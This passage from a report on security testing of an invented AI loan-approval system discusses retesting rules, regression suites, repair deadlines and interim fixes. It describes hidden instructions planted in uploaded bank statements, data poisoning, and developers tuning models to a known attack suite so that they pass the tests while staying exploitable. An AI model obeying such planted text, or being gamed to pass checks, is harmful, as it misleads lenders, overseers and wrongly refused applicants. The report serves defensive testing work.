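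Internal and outside testers can also divide the work. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* page tells public services to use a third party before a service enters public beta or handles real users' data, but warns against relying on outsiders alone. A team can run its own tests more cheaply and more often. At the lender, employees could rerun known attacks each week, while an outside firm looked for new ones and checked a sample of the employees' results. The lender could change firms every few years to get a fresh view, but it would have to teach each new firm how the system works.

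### Suppliers who refuse

The lender needs its suppliers' consent before anyone attacks their part of the system. Many software licences forbid reverse engineering, some forbid customers from publishing test results, and the terms of hosted AI services commonly ban attempts to bypass their safeguards. A tester who uploads 300 statements with hidden instructions could break those terms and get the lender's account suspended, which would also stop the lender from processing real loan applications.

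The best time to negotiate is before the lender buys the product. It could ask for permission to test an isolated account, a named contact who can approve attacks within a few days, the right to share findings with a regulator, and a promise not to suspend the live account because of an agreed test. A small lender may have too little bargaining power to get all this from a large AI company. DORA helps the firms it covers by requiring their contracts for critical or important functions to oblige technology suppliers to cooperate in threat-led tests. If testing a supplier for one customer could endanger its other customers, several financial firms can test the supplier together.

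When a supplier refuses, the testers can still examine the system around the missing part. They could replace the language model on the copy with a simple program that reports a salary of $3,500, and see whether any later check catches it. If none does, the lender knows that its safety depends entirely on a component it may not test, which is a reason to add an income check or change supplier. This test does not show how easily an applicant could make the real model report the wrong salary.

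### Personal data in the test

Testers may see information that the law protects, according to Open Security Architecture's text of CA-8. Using invented applicants mostly avoids this, but tests of data poisoning and membership inference need realistic training records. Even without a name, a bank statement can identify someone through an employer, a rent payment or regular visits to a clinic.

The lender could remove names and account numbers, keep the records on its own computers and let the testers export only totals and scores. If a flaw exposes a real applicant's file, the testers should collect only the minimum proof, such as one record number and a partly hidden screenshot, and tell the lender at once. Downloading 10,000 files to show that the flaw is serious would itself be a data breach.

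AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, so that others can check the results. An auditor who relied on real bank statements could have to store them for that long. The lender can reduce that risk by having testers use invented files wherever possible. It should also write a duty of confidentiality into the contract, because the final version of AB 1405 omits an earlier draft's ban on disclosing clients' confidential information.

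### Protection for testers who act in good faith

A hired tester can rely on written permission. The UK government's page recommends that the agreement also free testers from liability for disruption, provided they stop immediately if it occurs. An unpaid researcher is in several respects the most independent tester, but she usually has no agreement and may not know whether the company will welcome her work or sue her.

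US law now gives outside researchers somewhat more protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that researchers would not violate the main federal law against hacking if they broke job websites' terms of service by creating false profiles to look for discrimination. In 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research. But the department can change this policy, and it does not stop a company from suing.

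*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, since losing an account can end a project just as a lawsuit can. The paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that a company cannot give access only to researchers it likes.

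Critics worry that fraudsters would claim to be researchers after getting caught. A safe harbour can guard against this by requiring people to report flaws promptly, avoid real customers' data and take no money. But the invented lender could not fully protect a researcher. It can waive its own claims, but not those of the credit bureau or the language model's host, and it cannot authorise a crime against somebody else. A researcher who sends forged bank statements to the live system may also look like a fraudster until she explains herself.

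The lender could avoid much of this by opening a separate copy of the application form to outside researchers. The copy would use invented bureau records and pay out no money, and the lender's published rules would explicitly allow forged statements and hidden instructions. Researchers could then show, without obtaining a loan, that one for $8,000 would have gone through. The lender would have to keep the copy similar to the live system. It would also have to limit the number of queries, because fraudsters could practise on the copy too.

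## When a changed system must be tested again

If an outside firm spends two weeks testing the hypothetical loan system, the developer will replace the scoring model before the firm delivers its report. The lender can't afford a full penetration test every week, so it has to decide which changes require new tests and how much of the old report still applies.

### The calendar and the significant change

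Most security rules call for a new test after a fixed time and after any significant change, meaning one that makes earlier results an unreliable guide to the system's security. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires businesses that handle card data to test from inside and outside their network at least every 12 months, and after any significant upgrade or change to their infrastructure or applications. If a business separates card data from the rest of its network, it must also test that separation every year. Service providers must test the separation every six months, partly because their networks tend to change more often. The same reasoning suggests a shorter interval for a decision system that changes every week.

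New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies requires a penetration test at least once a year, under New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Section 500.5*. After "material system changes", it requires only prompt automated scans and a manual review of systems that the scans do not cover. An automated scan would not detect that a retrained model had started to approve loan applications with forged salaries. The manual review might, but only if the lender thought to include the scoring model. The rule dates from 2017, and the state finalised its most significant revision on 1 November 2023, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023).

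The UK Health Security Agency's *Penetration testing* (2025) tells software teams to use qualified, independent testers and to test before the first release, at least once a year and after any "significant architectural change". Its scorecard is looser, giving a green rating for "annual or change-driven tests", so a team could apparently do only one of the two and still be rated green. Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, from the government of New South Wales, goes furthest by also recommending a test after major new features and, for public-facing systems, after configuration changes.

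### Why "significant" is hard to apply to weekly retraining

The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?* lists changes that a business must at least consider. They include new or replaced hardware and software, changes to the flow or storage of card data, changes to supporting infrastructure, and new suppliers. The business itself judges whether each one is significant.

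If a lender borrowed this list, it would clearly cover adding a second credit bureau, which is a new supplier. But the list does not mention a higher cut-off, which could change many decisions without touching any software. Retraining is even harder to classify. The lender may need 52 penetration tests a year if each new model file counts as replaced software, but none if it counts as a routine data update. The British guidance also suggests that no test is needed, because retraining does not change the architecture.

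PCI DSS also requires businesses to compare critical files at least once a week to catch unauthorised changes, but the PCI Security Standards Council assumes that these files rarely change. The lender's weekly retraining changes its model file every week, so the check would trigger an alert whether the developer or an attacker had replaced the file. The lender can solve this by keeping a hash of each approved version and alerting only when the model file matches none of them.

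Small changes also add up. Suppose a system is retrained every week, and 2% of applications with a forged salary get past it at first. If that rate rises by half a percentage point a week, it reaches 28% after a year, although no single retraining looked significant.

It therefore makes more sense to define a significant change partly by how the system behaves. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes three triggers for hosted AI models. If a model's abilities or refusals shift beyond a threshold on fixed tests, or it gains a dangerous ability, the provider would have to evaluate it again in full. If its behaviour drifts beyond a threshold across a large set of prompts, the provider would have to update the documentation. If the provider changes a component around the model, such as a filter or the standing instructions, it would have to disclose the change. The thresholds are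 illustrative, and the paper does not settle which behaviours matter most.

The lender could adapt this by treating any change other than scheduled retraining as potentially significant. Retraining would count as significant if it changed more than 3% of decisions on a fixed set of applications, or if more of the stored attacks worked. For both tests, the lender should compare the retrained system with the last version that independent testers attacked.

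### What the rules for AI add

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European standard, requires deployers (which it calls "system operators") to test a system before deployment with the developer's support. It advises deployers and developers to use independent security testers with relevant skills. Developers are also advised to treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing. These provisions come almost word for word from the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

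Neither document defines "major", and retesting is only a "should", so an organisation can skip it and still meet the standard. Two less prominent requirements are more useful for the loan system. Organisations must review security risks whenever someone adds or updates a setting, which would include changing the cut-off. They must also repeat their checks on data when they revise a model through continuous learning, which arguably includes weekly retraining.

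The EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, to assess it against the Act's requirements before anyone uses it and again after a "substantial modification". A change is a substantial modification if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the developer fixed in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

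The developer could therefore retrain the loan model every week for years without a new assessment, as long as it had planned to, but using the model to screen tenants would require one. A planned retraining that left the model easy to fool would still breach the Act's security requirements, but it might not trigger a reassessment. A reassessment might not involve an outsider either, because developers of credit-scoring systems normally carry out their own. Abraham and Bucknall add that governance frameworks rarely tie terms like this to clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission gives an indicative threshold for general-purpose models, but it is based on computing power, so a new prompt, which uses almost none, would not reach it.

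These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to uses such as credit scoring in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 set the date at 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A private lender's system already in use by 2 December 2027 comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, so its developer has a reason to call changes minor.

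The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed policy for medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers normally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, they can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should have three parts, shown in the table for the invented lender.

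| Part of the plan | Content | The lender's version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Weekly retraining on newly completed loans, with the same 50 features and training code |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | Only loans with a confirmed income; accuracy within one point of the tested version; no rise in successful attacks; last week's model stays in use after a failure |
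| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | A gang could steer retraining with small repaid loans, so the developer scores a fixed set of suspicious applications on every version |

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that stays within it and passes the plan's tests. Other changes still go through the normal process. For the lender, adding a 51st feature would fall outside the plan.

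The approach suits weekly retraining because someone examines the method of change once instead of every result. But no regulator would check the lender's plan, so the developer could set pass marks that every version meets. The independent testers should therefore review the plan and try to get a deliberately weakened model past its tests on the isolated copy. They should also look for missing tests, because a plan that set only accuracy targets would let through a model as accurate as the last one but easier to manipulate.

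### Updates that create or bring back weaknesses

The best direct evidence comes from image classifiers. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) tested replacing each model in a set with each of the others. Even when the new model resisted attacks better on average, it misclassified about 2% to 6% of all test images under attack when the old model had classified them correctly. If the lender had 400 stored attacks that had all failed against the old model, the same rate would mean that 8 to 24 now worked. The lender's figure may well be lower, because weekly versions of one credit model probably resemble each other more than those classifiers did. Even so, a better average wouldn't prove that every weakness fixed earlier was still fixed.

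Language models can change without any action by the lender. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that drop came from formatting marks the later version added around its code, so it is weak evidence about programming skill. But formatting matters to a lender whose software needs a plain number. The paper also cites Anthropic's account of three faults in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 while the interface stayed the same.

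In one study, researchers ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on several Claude models. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safe-encoding test the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change by the provider. This is weak evidence, since the same prompt sometimes passed on one run and failed on another, so the failure could equally have been chance.

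Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine providers of hosted models disclose. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. It listed the releases publicly, but a customer who kept requesting that name would have received a different model after each one. None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation. One person scored the providers, though a second researcher checked the evidence.

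The lender should therefore request a dated version of its language model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a new version. All nine providers offered versioned names, but only five documented a way to fix the version. A dated version doesn't protect the lender from changes to the provider's filters, and providers eventually retire old versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September. The lender should run its tests for hidden instructions every week, even when it has made no changes of its own.

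### Which earlier results survive

Testers can work out what a change affects by following an attack through the system, from the text extractor to the cut-off. A test result still holds if the change comes after the part that the testers measured. If the lender moves the cut-off, the language model will process the forged statement as before, but the system may now approve an application that it refused earlier.

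The table applies this to seven changes in the invented system.

| Change | Results that survive | What testers must rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Routine retraining | Logins and access to records; how the language model reads statements; most tests of reviewers | Stored forgeries and a new automated search on the scoring model; the fixed suspicious applications; a periodic test for membership inference |
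| New feature, such as the age of a phone number | Logins; hidden-instruction tests, up to the figures the model extracts | The list of values an attacker can change and the rules linking them; the search; poisoning tests; the effect of any new reason in refusal letters |
| Cut-off moved from 10% to 12% | All extracted figures and scores | Decisions, which testers can recalculate from stored scores; new forgeries aimed at 12%; reviewer tests, because the mix of files has changed |
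| Edited prompt | Scoring-model tests that start from fixed figures | All hidden-instruction tests; accuracy on genuine statements; complete attacks from upload to decision |
| Replaced base model (the language model) | Scoring-model tests that start from fixed figures; logins | Everything in the row above, with new attacks adapted to the new model; an ordinary test of any new connection |
| New data supplier | Hidden-instruction tests | An ordinary test of the connection; who can alter the supplier's records; what happens when it is offline; the scoring model, once it uses the new data |
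| Removal of human review | Tests of automatic approvals | Attacks that get honest applicants refused; the appeals process; the severity of every finding that relied on a reviewer to correct it |

Testers should store scores as well as decisions, because a change in the cut-off can make a failed forgery succeed. For example, a forgery that lowers a score from 14% to 10.2% fails at a cut-off of 10% but succeeds at 12%. With stored scores, the lender can find all such cases in its old results within minutes, without submitting any documents.

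Removing human review doesn't change any model and might not appear on any list of technical changes. Since the lender's staff review only refusals, removing their review would even stop fraudsters from talking a reviewer into a loan. But if a planted payment reference got an honest applicant refused, the refusal would now stand unless she appealed.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that an organisation that replaces an AI agent's base model should suspend the agent, discard the record of normal behaviour used to monitor it, and build a new record before the agent returns to work. The proposal allows no exceptions for the two highest-risk classes. This is strict, but a monitor that compares the new model with the old model's behaviour could raise constant false alarms or miss a real problem.

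The lender will often want to change the prompt and the base model together, since a prompt written for one model may not suit another. *AI Assurance* (2026) considers this the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change separately first. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time before the update and 9% after it. If the old model with the new prompt gives 2%, and the new model with the old prompt gives 8%, the new model is the likely cause. If both give 2%, the weakness arises only from the combination. Separate tests would miss it, so the testers always have to test the final version too.

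### A regression suite for every release

A regression suite is a stored set of past attacks that the lender reruns automatically on every new version. Chishti and colleagues recommend dividing such a suite by type of risk, with a separate pass mark for each, and blocking a release for review if any part fails. The lender's suite might have separate parts for forged salaries, hidden instructions, attempts to open other applicants' records, and attacks that get honest people refused. A single overall pass rate could improve because the system got better at spotting forged PDFs, even while it refused more honest applicants.

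The suite also needs ordinary applications. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the change between two versions as

*D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]*

Here *gₜ(x)* is the outcome that version *t* gives for input *x*, so *D* is the share of inputs whose outcome changes. Suppose the lender runs 1,000 stored applications, of which 11 move from refusal to approval and 13 move the other way. *D* is 2.4%, although the approval rate has fallen by only 0.2 percentage points. Some of those 24 changes may be improvements, so staff can use the result to choose which files to inspect, but not to decide whether to reject the version.

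*D* also misses changes that do not affect the outcome. If the language model starts to read an income of $2,500 as $2,800 and the system still refuses the loan, *D* is zero for that applicant. The suite should therefore also record the extracted income and the score.

Some differences in results are only noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures this noise by comparing two samples from the same model before comparing different versions. The lender can do the same by running last week's version twice. The scoring model should give identical results both times, but the language model may not. The paper also reports a change that affected only some kinds of behaviour, which a single overall score would have missed.

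Testing 52 weekly releases at a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about 2.6 false alarms a year (52 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one is 93% if the weeks are independent. With six separate parts, each tested at 5%, the expected number rises to 15.6. Chishti and colleagues warn that strict thresholds cause too many false alarms and lenient ones miss real failures, and they don't yet have a method for choosing between them.

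The lender can reduce false alarms by retesting a failed part on fresh files. If both tests have a 5% false-alarm rate, a single part will block a harmless release about once every eight years (52 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.13 a year). Retesting also lowers sensitivity, because two tests that each detect a real change 80% of the time will both detect it only 64% of the time. However, the suite would have another chance to detect a lasting weakness the following week. Last week's model can stay in use during the retest, so the delay does little harm. The lender must fix the number of retests in advance, because even a flawed model will eventually pass if staff can keep rerunning the test.

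This arithmetic applies to changes in a success rate. If a stored forgery gets a loan that the previous version refused, that forgery is a working attack, and the lender should investigate it even if the change in the success rate is not statistically significant.

### The loan system through one year

The independent testers attack the first version before launch. The next table shows an invented year after that, with the effort in person-days.

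| Week | Event | Testing | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–52 | Weekly retraining | Regression suite, plus half a day to read the results | 26 |
| 14 | Cut-off moves from 10% to 12% | Recalculated decisions, new forgeries, test files for reviewers | 3 |
| 23 | The host retires the language model | Replacement model and new prompt, separately and together | 10 |
| 31 | Researchers publish a new way to hide text | The new attack on the current version, then added to the suite | 2 |
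| 40 | A second credit bureau supplies data | Ordinary test of the connection, new forgeries | 5 |
| 52 | A year has passed | Full independent test | 20 |

The total is 66 person-days, or $99,000 at $1,500 a day. That is about what the lender would lose on 12 fraudulent loans of $8,000 each. Testing every release in full would take 1,040 person-days and cost $1.56 million, and it would be nearly useless because the developer would replace each version before its two-week test ended. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the suite and counts only the lender's losses, not the harm to people wrongly refused loans.

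The lender's own staff can run the suite and do the retesting that the moved cut-off requires. Replacing the language model invalidates so many results that outside testers should do at least part of the work that follows. The lender could buy a block of days of testers' time in advance to avoid negotiating a new contract for each change.

The event in week 31 requires a test even though nobody has changed the system. Digital NSW makes the same point about ordinary software, which can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability. Most of the credit models that Simonetto and colleagues attacked looked safe until someone built a stronger attack. PCI DSS requires testers to consider threats from the previous 12 months, but a fraudster can copy an attack the day it is published. Someone at the lender should read new research every month and check whether an attacker in the threat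 model could use it.

The annual test is still needed even if all these triggers work, because the lender decides which changes are significant and may have misjudged some. The outside testers should compare the current system with the one they tested a year earlier and look for changes that nobody reported. ETSI recommends keeping an audit log of changes to prompts and other settings, which would make this comparison much easier.

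Little evidence supports testing every 12 months. The interval is mostly a convention, and DORA's threat-led tests can be three years apart. A new system would benefit from a second full test after six months, since the lender will still be learning which changes matter. If two annual tests in a row find nothing that the suite and the smaller tests had missed, the lender could reasonably move some of the annual test's budget to more testing after changes. It should first check that the testers were good enough, because the PCI Security Standards Council says that a test that finds nothing is typically a sign of a weak tester.

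### Training to the suite

A developer that has to pass the same test suite every week will learn what is in it. It may add the stored attacks to the training data or adjust the model until those attacks fail. This blocks the stored attacks but may leave the model open to similar ones. When Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the bank's overdraft model on successful attacks, the same search found no new ones, but nobody tried a different search.

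Abraham and Bucknall expect the same problem with any fixed threshold, because providers could optimise for the reference tests while their models drift in ways those tests don't measure. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving a private set to qualified outsiders, but concede that neither will eliminate the problem.

The lender could let its independent testers keep 200 attacks hidden from the developer, drawn in the same way as 200 in the shared suite. If two of the shared attacks succeed and 18 of the hidden ones do, the developer has probably tuned the model to the shared suite. The testers should tell the developer which type of attack worked but withhold the files, or the developer will soon know the hidden set as well as the shared one. Withholding the files makes the model harder to repair, so the testers could release a few examples after each test and replace them with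 new ones.

New attacks make the suite harder to learn but also make results harder to compare over time. If the attack success rate rises from 2% to 5% in the week that the testers replace half the files, the model may be weaker or the new files may be harder to resist. *RADE* recommends keeping a permanent set alongside a fresh one. Before retiring any files, the lender can also run the old and new ones once on the same version of the model to see how much of the difference comes from the files.

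## How fast findings can be fixed

Paradox.ai closed the McHire flaws, one of which was a weak password, in about a day. A lender's scoring model that accepts forged salaries can take longer to fix, because its developer may have to retrain it, check that the new version still predicts defaults, and have the testers attack it again. Most repair deadlines in security were developed for ordinary software, so a lender needs to know the assumptions behind a deadline before adopting it.

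### Deadlines for ordinary software

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets repair deadlines for civilian federal agencies, and the FedRAMP programme certifies the cloud services those agencies use. The table compares their deadlines with two that private companies often follow.

| Rule | Limit | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's 2019 directive (revoked) | 15 days for critical flaws, 30 for high | CISA's scan first detects the flaw |
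| CISA's 2021 directive (revoked) | Two weeks for most flaws, six months for older ones | CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| CISA's 2026 directive | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade | CISA lists the flaw or the agency finds it, whichever comes first |
| FedRAMP's 2026 rules | 12 hours to 192 days | The supplier has evaluated the flaw |
| PCI DSS, for payment cards | One month for critical patches | The software's maker releases the patch |
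| Disclosure custom | 90 days | A researcher reports the flaw to the maker |

CISA (2026) issued the current directive, BOD 26-04, on 10 June 2026. Agencies must answer four questions about each flaw, listed in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*: whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker gains total or only partial control. Agencies have three calendar days to fix a flaw with the worst answer to all four. Summaries of the directive disagree about which other flaws have the same deadline. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) includes any flaw that meets three of the criteria, while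 *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by the security vendor Tenable, includes every catalogued flaw that gives total control.

The starting point in the table comes from the ENKVA newsletter *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), and recent cases are consistent with it. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that CISA added two flaws in the programming language PHP to the catalogue on 26 October 2026 and told agencies to fix them by 29 October.

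Three days may be too short for many agencies. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could manage it, Federal News Network reported. CISA says few flaws will need such speed. At one large agency, 1% fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. But the same article cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time was 43 days, which presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, since most remained at least partly open. These figures are for ordinary software, and repairing models involves more steps.

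FedRAMP's rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027 for suppliers that follow a corrective plan, according to FedRAMP (2026). Suppliers have 2 to 14 days from detection to evaluate a flaw, depending on their certification class, according to *FedRAMP 2026 vulnerability rules make reachability a requirement* by the vendor Endor Labs. The time limit for repairs then ranges from 12 hours for the most dangerous findings to 192 days for the least dangerous, according to *FedRAMP VDR & VER* by Anecdotes, another vendor.

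The last two rows of the table show how much the starting point matters. PCI DSS counts from the release of a patch, so a flaw with no patch can stay open for a year without breaching that limit. The 90-day custom, which Google's Project Zero team made popular, lets the researcher publish the details after 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. This puts pressure on the maker but doesn't require a repair.

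### Why a model flaw differs

If a lender applied the PCI DSS rule to its scoring model, the deadline would never start, because nobody releases patches for the model. CISA's three-day limit also assumes that a patch or other remedy already exists, as the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and the guidance does not cover flaws without one. In October 2026 attackers broke into a fully patched Ivanti VPN device by combining three flaws. CISA gave agencies three days to fix one of them, but another had no patch and was not in the catalogue, according to SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*.

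The catalogue lists only flaws with a CVE number, the identifier for publicly known software vulnerabilities. A hidden sentence that fools one lender's statement reader would probably never get a number, even if many fraudsters used it. The lender should instead ask whether anyone has already used the attack against it or a similar company.

A model also has no faulty line of code for the developer to correct. The developer can add examples of the attack to the training data, remove a feature or change the training method, but learns only afterwards whether the change worked. Retraining sometimes works. After retraining at BGL BNP Paribas, Ghamizi and colleagues' search failed on all 4,000 requests, which by the rule of three puts its success rate below about 0.08%. But at the speed of the original search, a five-day retest would cover only about 830 requests, and failure on all of them would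 put the upper bound at 0.36%.

Even a successful repair can shift errors onto other people. Suppose the developer of the invented loan system adds many applications with forged salaries to the training data and labels them as defaults. The forgeries all show a sudden rise in income, so the model learns to treat recent pay rises as a sign of default. The table shows what happens to 1,000 honest applicants who would have repaid.

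| Applicants who would have repaid | Wrongly refused before the repair | Wrongly refused after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who recently changed jobs | 10 | 25 |
| 900 others | 90 | 80 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 105 |

The overall error rate barely changes, from 10% to 10.5%, but people who recently changed jobs are now two and a half times as likely to be wrongly refused. If one protected group changes jobs more often than others, the security fix has also created a fairness problem. So besides repeating the attack, the lender needs to validate the new version and compare its effect on different groups.

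### A 35-day repair

The next table gives a time budget in calendar days for the invented lender. It assumes the developer already knows the cause, does the steps one after another and succeeds at the first attempt.

| Step | Days | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 3 | The testers have supplied enough examples of the attack |
| Validation | 10 | Staff compare predictions with known outcomes across regions and loan sizes |
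| Group-fairness check | 5 | The lender already holds suitable data on protected groups |
| Retest | 5 | The lender has reserved the outside testers in advance |
| Approval | 5 | A committee meets every week |
| Staged release | 7 | The new version handles a tenth of applications for a week |
| Total | 35 | |

A 15-day limit like the one for critical flaws in CISA's 2019 directive would expire before the lender had finished the fairness check. The lender could save ten days by running validation, the fairness check and the retest at the same time. It could save another seven by releasing the new version to everyone at once, but the whole fix would still take 18 days. Automated validation might bring the total below 15 days at some lenders, while a large bank with several approval committees could need months.

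The staged release is the step a hurried lender is most tempted to drop, because it comes last. It covers about 190 applications, so even if none of them goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be about 1.6%. This is enough applications to catch a version that refuses nearly everyone or crashes on certain documents, but too few to find a rare weakness.

The order of the steps matters more if the first repair fails. If each new version has an even chance of passing the retest, the developer can expect one failure on average before a success. When the retest comes after validation and the fairness check, each failure adds 23 days (3 + 10 + 5 + 5) and the average repair takes 58 days. Retesting straight after retraining reduces the delay per failure to eight days and the average repair to 43.

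The hypothetical developer will also release about five routine weekly versions during the 35 days, all with the old flaw. It has to put the fix into the data or code that every weekly run uses, or the next retraining could undo it. The lender's committee should therefore approve the new training method, not just one model file. Routine versions can go live within a week only because they follow a method that testers have already examined.

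### Interim measures and their side effects

Attackers can be quick. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the hours before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. But MeriTalk reports that the security company CrowdStrike had still seen no successful attacks two days after the patch. CISA told organisations that could not update at once to take the affected systems offline, and said a firewall might give some protection.

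An interim measure likewise limits the harm from a flaw in a decision system until the developer removes the flaw. The invented lender could take at least six such measures.

| Measure | Example | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Return to last month's scoring model | Old flaws may return, and last month's version may have the same weakness |
| Stricter cut-off | Approve only scores below 8% instead of 10% | Honest applicants between 8% and 10% lose their loans |
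| Dropped feature | Ignore salaries from uploaded statements | Predictions get worse, especially for people with no other proof of income |
| Rate limit | Accept one application per device per week | Couples who share a computer and people who apply at a library have to wait |
| Manual review | Confirm income before some approvals | Loans take longer, and overloaded reviewers make more mistakes |
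| Suspension | Stop automatic approvals or close the form | Everyone waits, including people with urgent bills |

The right response depends on the attack. A rollback works against data poisoning if the lender still has a version of the model from before the gang's first small loan. It does not help against a hidden sentence, because the scoring model never reads the statements. A rate limit slows someone who is copying the model with queries, but it does not stop a single applicant with a forged PDF. Dropping a feature such as salary is hard because the model expects 50 values. The developer would have to give every applicant the same average salary, and the scores could be badly wrong for people who earn much more or less.

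The lender should calculate the side effects of a stricter cut-off before adopting it. Suppose forged salaries produce three bad loans a week, and 6% of applicants, about 115 a week, score between 8% and 10%. If the lender lowers the cut-off from 10% to 8%, it refuses all 115. If around 9% of them would have defaulted, it turns away more than 100 good borrowers a week to stop at most three fraudsters. Those fraudsters can also get around the new cut-off by claiming a salary of $4,500 instead of $3,500, which brings their scores below 8%.

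The lender could instead confirm the income of those 115 applicants with their employers. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 29 hours a week, compared with almost 290 hours for all of the roughly 1,150 weekly approvals. The lender should also check a random sample of the lower scores, in case fraudsters start to claim higher salaries.

If these checks started two days after the finding and stopped 80% of the forgeries, the lender would make about four bad loans over the 35 days instead of 15, and lose roughly $30,000 instead of $120,000.

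Interim measures also need brief tests. The lender can rerun the relevant attacks and 1,000 ordinary applications on the isolated copy. At ten seconds each, the ordinary applications take less than three hours. Each measure should also have an expiry date. Otherwise, a cut-off that someone lowered in a hurry could stay at 8% for years because nobody remembers why it was changed.

### Three clocks

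A single deadline gives the lender too little time for a proper repair or attackers too much time to exploit the flaw. Separate limits work better for the interim measure, the permanent fix and the review of people the system has already treated wrongly. The invented lender might use these limits, with the severity ratings it agreed with its testers.

| Clock | Critical | High | Medium | It stops when |
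|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measure | 1 day | 3 days | 14 days | A short test shows that the harm has fallen to an agreed level |
| Permanent fix | 45 days | 45 days | 90 days | The new version has passed an independent retest and handles all applications |
| Review of past decisions | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | Everyone affected has a new decision |

All three time limits start when the lender receives a finding that its staff can reproduce from the report. If they started when the developer accepted the finding, the developer could delay them for weeks by disputing the severity. The one-day limit is realistic because the lender can change a cut-off or send files to reviewers without retraining anything. The 45-day limit is the sum of the 35-day budget, eight days for one failed attempt and two days to find the cause.

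Critical and high findings have the same deadline for a permanent fix because a more serious flaw doesn't make the fix quicker to validate. They differ in how soon the lender must contain the harm. If no interim measure works for a critical finding, the lender should suspend the affected kind of decision until the fix is ready.

Inside Privacy notes that under CISA's directive, an agency that removes a vulnerable system from the internet may get more time to repair it. FedRAMP accepts that a supplier may not need to remove a flaw at all once attackers can no longer exploit it automatically or reach it from the internet. The lender should be more cautious, because its form must stay open to the public and an attacker can return with a different forgery.

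### Reviewing the people already affected

CISA warned that a software patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. For the worst flaws, agencies must therefore also look for signs of an earlier break-in. Similarly, repairing a lending model doesn't give loans to people whom the old version wrongly refused.

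In its guidance, CISA tells agencies to collect evidence before they apply a critical patch, because the patch could destroy that evidence. The lender faces this problem every week, when retraining replaces the model that made the disputed decisions. On the first day, the lender should save the model, prompt, settings, uploaded files and logs from the period of the attack.

The next step is to find the people affected. In the invented case of the planted payment reference, staff can search bank statements for similar text, but an attacker may have used other wordings. A broader method is to remove all payment references from the stored statements of everyone the system refused during the attack, then rerun the files on the same model version. If the attack lasted eight weeks, this would involve about 6,100 applications and take about 17 hours of computing. Anyone whose refusal becomes an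 approval was probably affected, though the lender should run each file several times to be sure.

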